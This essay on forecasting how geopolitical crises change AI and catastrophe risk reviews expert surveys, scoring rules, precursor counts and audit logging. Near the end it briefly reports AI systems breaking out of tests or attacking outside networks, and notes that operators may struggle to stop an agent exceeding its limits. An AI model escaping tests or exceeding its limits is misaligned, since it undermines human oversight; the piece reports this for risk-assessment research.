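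An invasion of Taiwan has a smaller multiplier than Russia–US fighting in the third column but a larger one in the last, because experts thought an invasion much more likely and their overall forecasts already included more of its danger. The conversion is rough, since medians from separate questions can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. Oddly, experts found an invasion of Taiwan more alarming than actual fighting between China and the United States.

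Researchers can run such checks far more cheaply on AI forecasters than on people. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests whether a model's forecasts obey the rules of probability, including Bayes' rule, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes several checks on conditional probabilities. But consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a model that answered 50% to all four questions in the example would pass the weighted-average check.

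### What experts have answered so far

Experts and superforecasters in the nuclear survey disagreed much more about the overall risk than about the effect of a conflict. The median expert gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2045 and the median superforecaster 1%, but their multipliers were 3.1 and 2.8 for Russia–US fighting, and 2.3 and 1.9 for an invasion of Taiwan. This supports the idea that a crisis multiplier is easier to estimate than the risk it multiplies, although individual answers varied a lot. For Russia–US fighting, a quarter of the experts gave a multiplier of at least 11.8 and another quarter gave 1.5 or less.

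Forecasters disagree much more about baselines for AI. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. If both groups accepted the same crisis multiplier, their forecasts would still differ about 170-fold.

The AI study closest in design is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). Its forecasts are conditional on what AI can do rather than on a crisis. The researchers asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on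 a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The experts also estimated the risk with safeguards in place. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get around their safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers. A crisis question could use the same design, asking for the risk in a crisis with and without a rule that a second analyst must check every AI-written report.

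An overall forecast of 0.3% and a conditional one of 1.5% are consistent only if the chance of AI matching the virologists was 20% or less. That fit with what most participants believed, since they didn't expect AI to do so until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. An expert who took the conditional forecast literally should then have raised their overall forecast to about 1.5%.

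The next survey showed no such jump. After August 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader outcome, which also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panel was a different mix of people, and some of them may not have known about o3's result. Still, experts who say in a calm year that a crisis would raise the risk tenfold may not raise their forecasts tenfold when one begins.

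The median also doesn't show how much the answers differed. The middle half of the 77 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Charts in the earlier biorisk study show a 95% confidence interval around each median, which measures uncertainty about the median rather than the spread of the experts' answers.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to estimate the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2100, the estimates were 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. These answers could inform a capability factor, but the condition again does not involve war.

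No survey or public forecasting question from 2026 appears to ask for the probability of an AI-involved catastrophe both with and without a war or a US–China crisis. Two surveys come close. For one of them, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked what a US–China conflict would do to AI and collected 362 responses for the Council on Foreign Relations. About 53% thought it would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands, and 53% thought it would fragment the rules governing AI. These answers show the direction of the expected effects but not their probability, and neither outcome is a catastrophe.

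For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners recruited through professional networks. About a quarter (26%) gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Separately, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce that risk. The survey did not ask how a crisis would change AI risk, which is what a crisis factor measures. It could have done so by asking the same people for their catastrophe estimate with and without a US–China crisis.

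### Why scores say little about rare events

A paired question has one forecast for a year with a crisis and one for a year without, and a referee can score at most one of them. Each forecast works like a conditional bet, an idea of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. *Compound conditionals as random quantities and Boolean algebras* (2022) explains that such a bet is void unless its condition is met. In a year without a crisis, the crisis forecast therefore gets no score.

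Scores are uninformative even when the crisis comes. Referees can use the Brier score, which is a squared error, or the *log score*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both, and both are *proper*, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report their true beliefs. If one forecaster gives a 2% chance of an AI-involved catastrophe in each crisis and another gives 0.1%, their scores will be nearly the same after a crisis without such a catastrophe.

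| Outcome of one crisis | Brier, 2% forecast | Brier, 0.1% forecast | Log, 2% forecast | Log, 0.1% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.0004 | 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Catastrophe | 0.960 | 0.998 | 3.9 | 6.9 |

If the true risk is 2% per crisis, there is a 67% chance that 20 crises pass without a catastrophe, in which case the forecaster who said 0.1% has the better score under both rules. That forecaster, though wrong, is more likely than not to be ahead after any number of crises up to 34.

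If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 2% chance and another gives it 0.1%, their Brier scores differ by only about 4% when it happens. The log score separates them better, but the ranking then depends on a single event. The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to think hard. Someone who believes the chance is 2% but carelessly writes 0.1% worsens their expected score by only 0.00036.

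Williams and colleagues partly got around this in the nuclear survey with *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting the experts' median forecast. It gives an immediate result and works reasonably well if the panel's judgment is sound. But the biorisk panel was badly wrong about when AI would match the virologists, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded anyone who shared its mistake.

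A published forecast can also change the outcome. If the Pentagon reads that AI errors become ten times as common in a crisis, it may add checks that prevent those errors, making the forecast look wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast may not exist when forecasts affect outcomes, and that conditional forecasts can solve this problem, as when climate scientists predict temperatures for several levels of pollution. A crisis forecaster could likewise give one estimate for current checking rules and another for stricter ones.

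### Forecasting precursors instead

Precursor events happen often enough to score. Before a crisis, forecasters could give probabilities for how many of these a referee will count in its first 90 days:

- AI-written intelligence reports that reviewers find seriously false, counted separately by whether anyone caught them before forces acted,
- unintended engagements, in which a weapon or vehicle operating autonomously fires on or hits something its operators did not select, and
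- intrusions by AI agents into military, power or communications networks.

A single crisis can then provide strong evidence. Suppose one forecaster expects ten seriously false reports in 90 days, another expects two, and reviewers find eight. If errors occur independently, that count is about 130 times as likely under the first forecast. The ratio is smaller if errors cluster, for example because one faulty update produces five of the eight. Twenty crises without a catastrophe would favour the forecaster who gave a 0.1% chance of one over the forecaster who gave 2% by only 1.5 to 1.

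People without access to secrets can count some precursors. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that Google briefly let Google Earth users generate artificial satellite images in July 2026. Within a day, fake pictures of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, were circulating. The Federation of American Scientists had warned days earlier that the tool could also produce a fake missile base on alert.

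A good precursor question has an uncertain answer that would change the risk estimate a lot. To find such questions for *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which near-term events would change their estimates of AI risk, and ended up with 75 questions. Some countable events don't make good questions. For example, the AI Incident Database includes AI-assisted layoffs, but a count of them would change few people's estimate of the chance of war.

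### Why precursor skill may not carry over

Parry and colleagues tested the link between the two kinds of forecast directly. Their 77 forecasters predicted the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with the internet only and some with language models as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. The models were from mid-2025 and are now well out of date.

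The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial's results best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from the whole panel's 0.3%, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range of more than 70-fold. They had shown that they understood how novices perform in a laboratory, but the outbreak forecast also depends on how many people would want to release a virus and whether anyone would stop them.

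Someone who predicts false intelligence reports well knows about software and overworked analysts, but may know little about how Beijing would react to a boarding. A command that produces fewer false reports can even be more dangerous. If one command produces 20 and catches 95% of them, one gets through. If another produces eight and catches 75%, two get through.

A precursor can also make a catastrophe less likely. About 15% of respondents to the nuclear survey said that an accidental nuclear detonation would lower their forecast of catastrophe because it would be a wake-up call. Some members of the institute's 2026 panel similarly expected AI disasters to prompt protective rules before the disasters killed 10% of humanity.

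Forecasters can narrow the gap by also predicting rarer and more serious events, such as an order to use force based on a false report, then the use of force, then deaths. The institute's 2026 panel has already forecast an event near the most serious end of this range, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that this happens by 2050 and, if it does, a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. That implies roughly a 15% chance by 2031, which is high enough to score the forecast within a few years.

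### What to log, and who should do it

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor can't supply these counts. They rely on news reports, so they miss errors that an office corrects quietly. They also don't record how many AI-written reports the office produced, a number needed to calculate an error rate.

Military commands and intelligence agencies would have to keep the main log themselves. For each AI-assisted report, it should record the system and its version, the date, the command, who checked the report, and whether the subject was a rival great power. For each error, it should also record when someone found the error and what forces were doing at the time.

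Inspectors general should audit a random sample of reports, because people look harder for errors when a ship is about to be boarded. They should audit the same number each week in calm and in crisis. At 50 a week, they would audit 600 reports in a 12-week crisis. If one report in 10,000 contains a serious error, they would expect to find only 0.06 serious errors. The audit therefore has to record lesser errors too, such as claims with no source. If one report in 50 contains a lesser error, they would expect to find 12.

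AI companies would have to log the occasions when their systems break out of tests or attack outside networks. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed such an incident on July 21, Anthropic disclosed three on July 30, and the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on August 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the disclosures varied widely in detail and rigour, and ask what a standard form should contain. The form should at least give separate dates for the incident and its discovery. A cluster of reports within two weeks may mean that several systems reached the same capability, or only that one company's announcement prompted others to search their records.

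A referee with security clearance could reduce the problem of secrecy by resolving the questions and publishing only the totals. Commands would still have a reason to underreport errors if the totals embarrassed them, which is another argument for outside audits. Operators may also fail to notice some errors. In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 26% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect, stop and correct an AI agent that exceeded its limits. A crisis factor based on American logs would also leave out China's errors in a US–China crisis.
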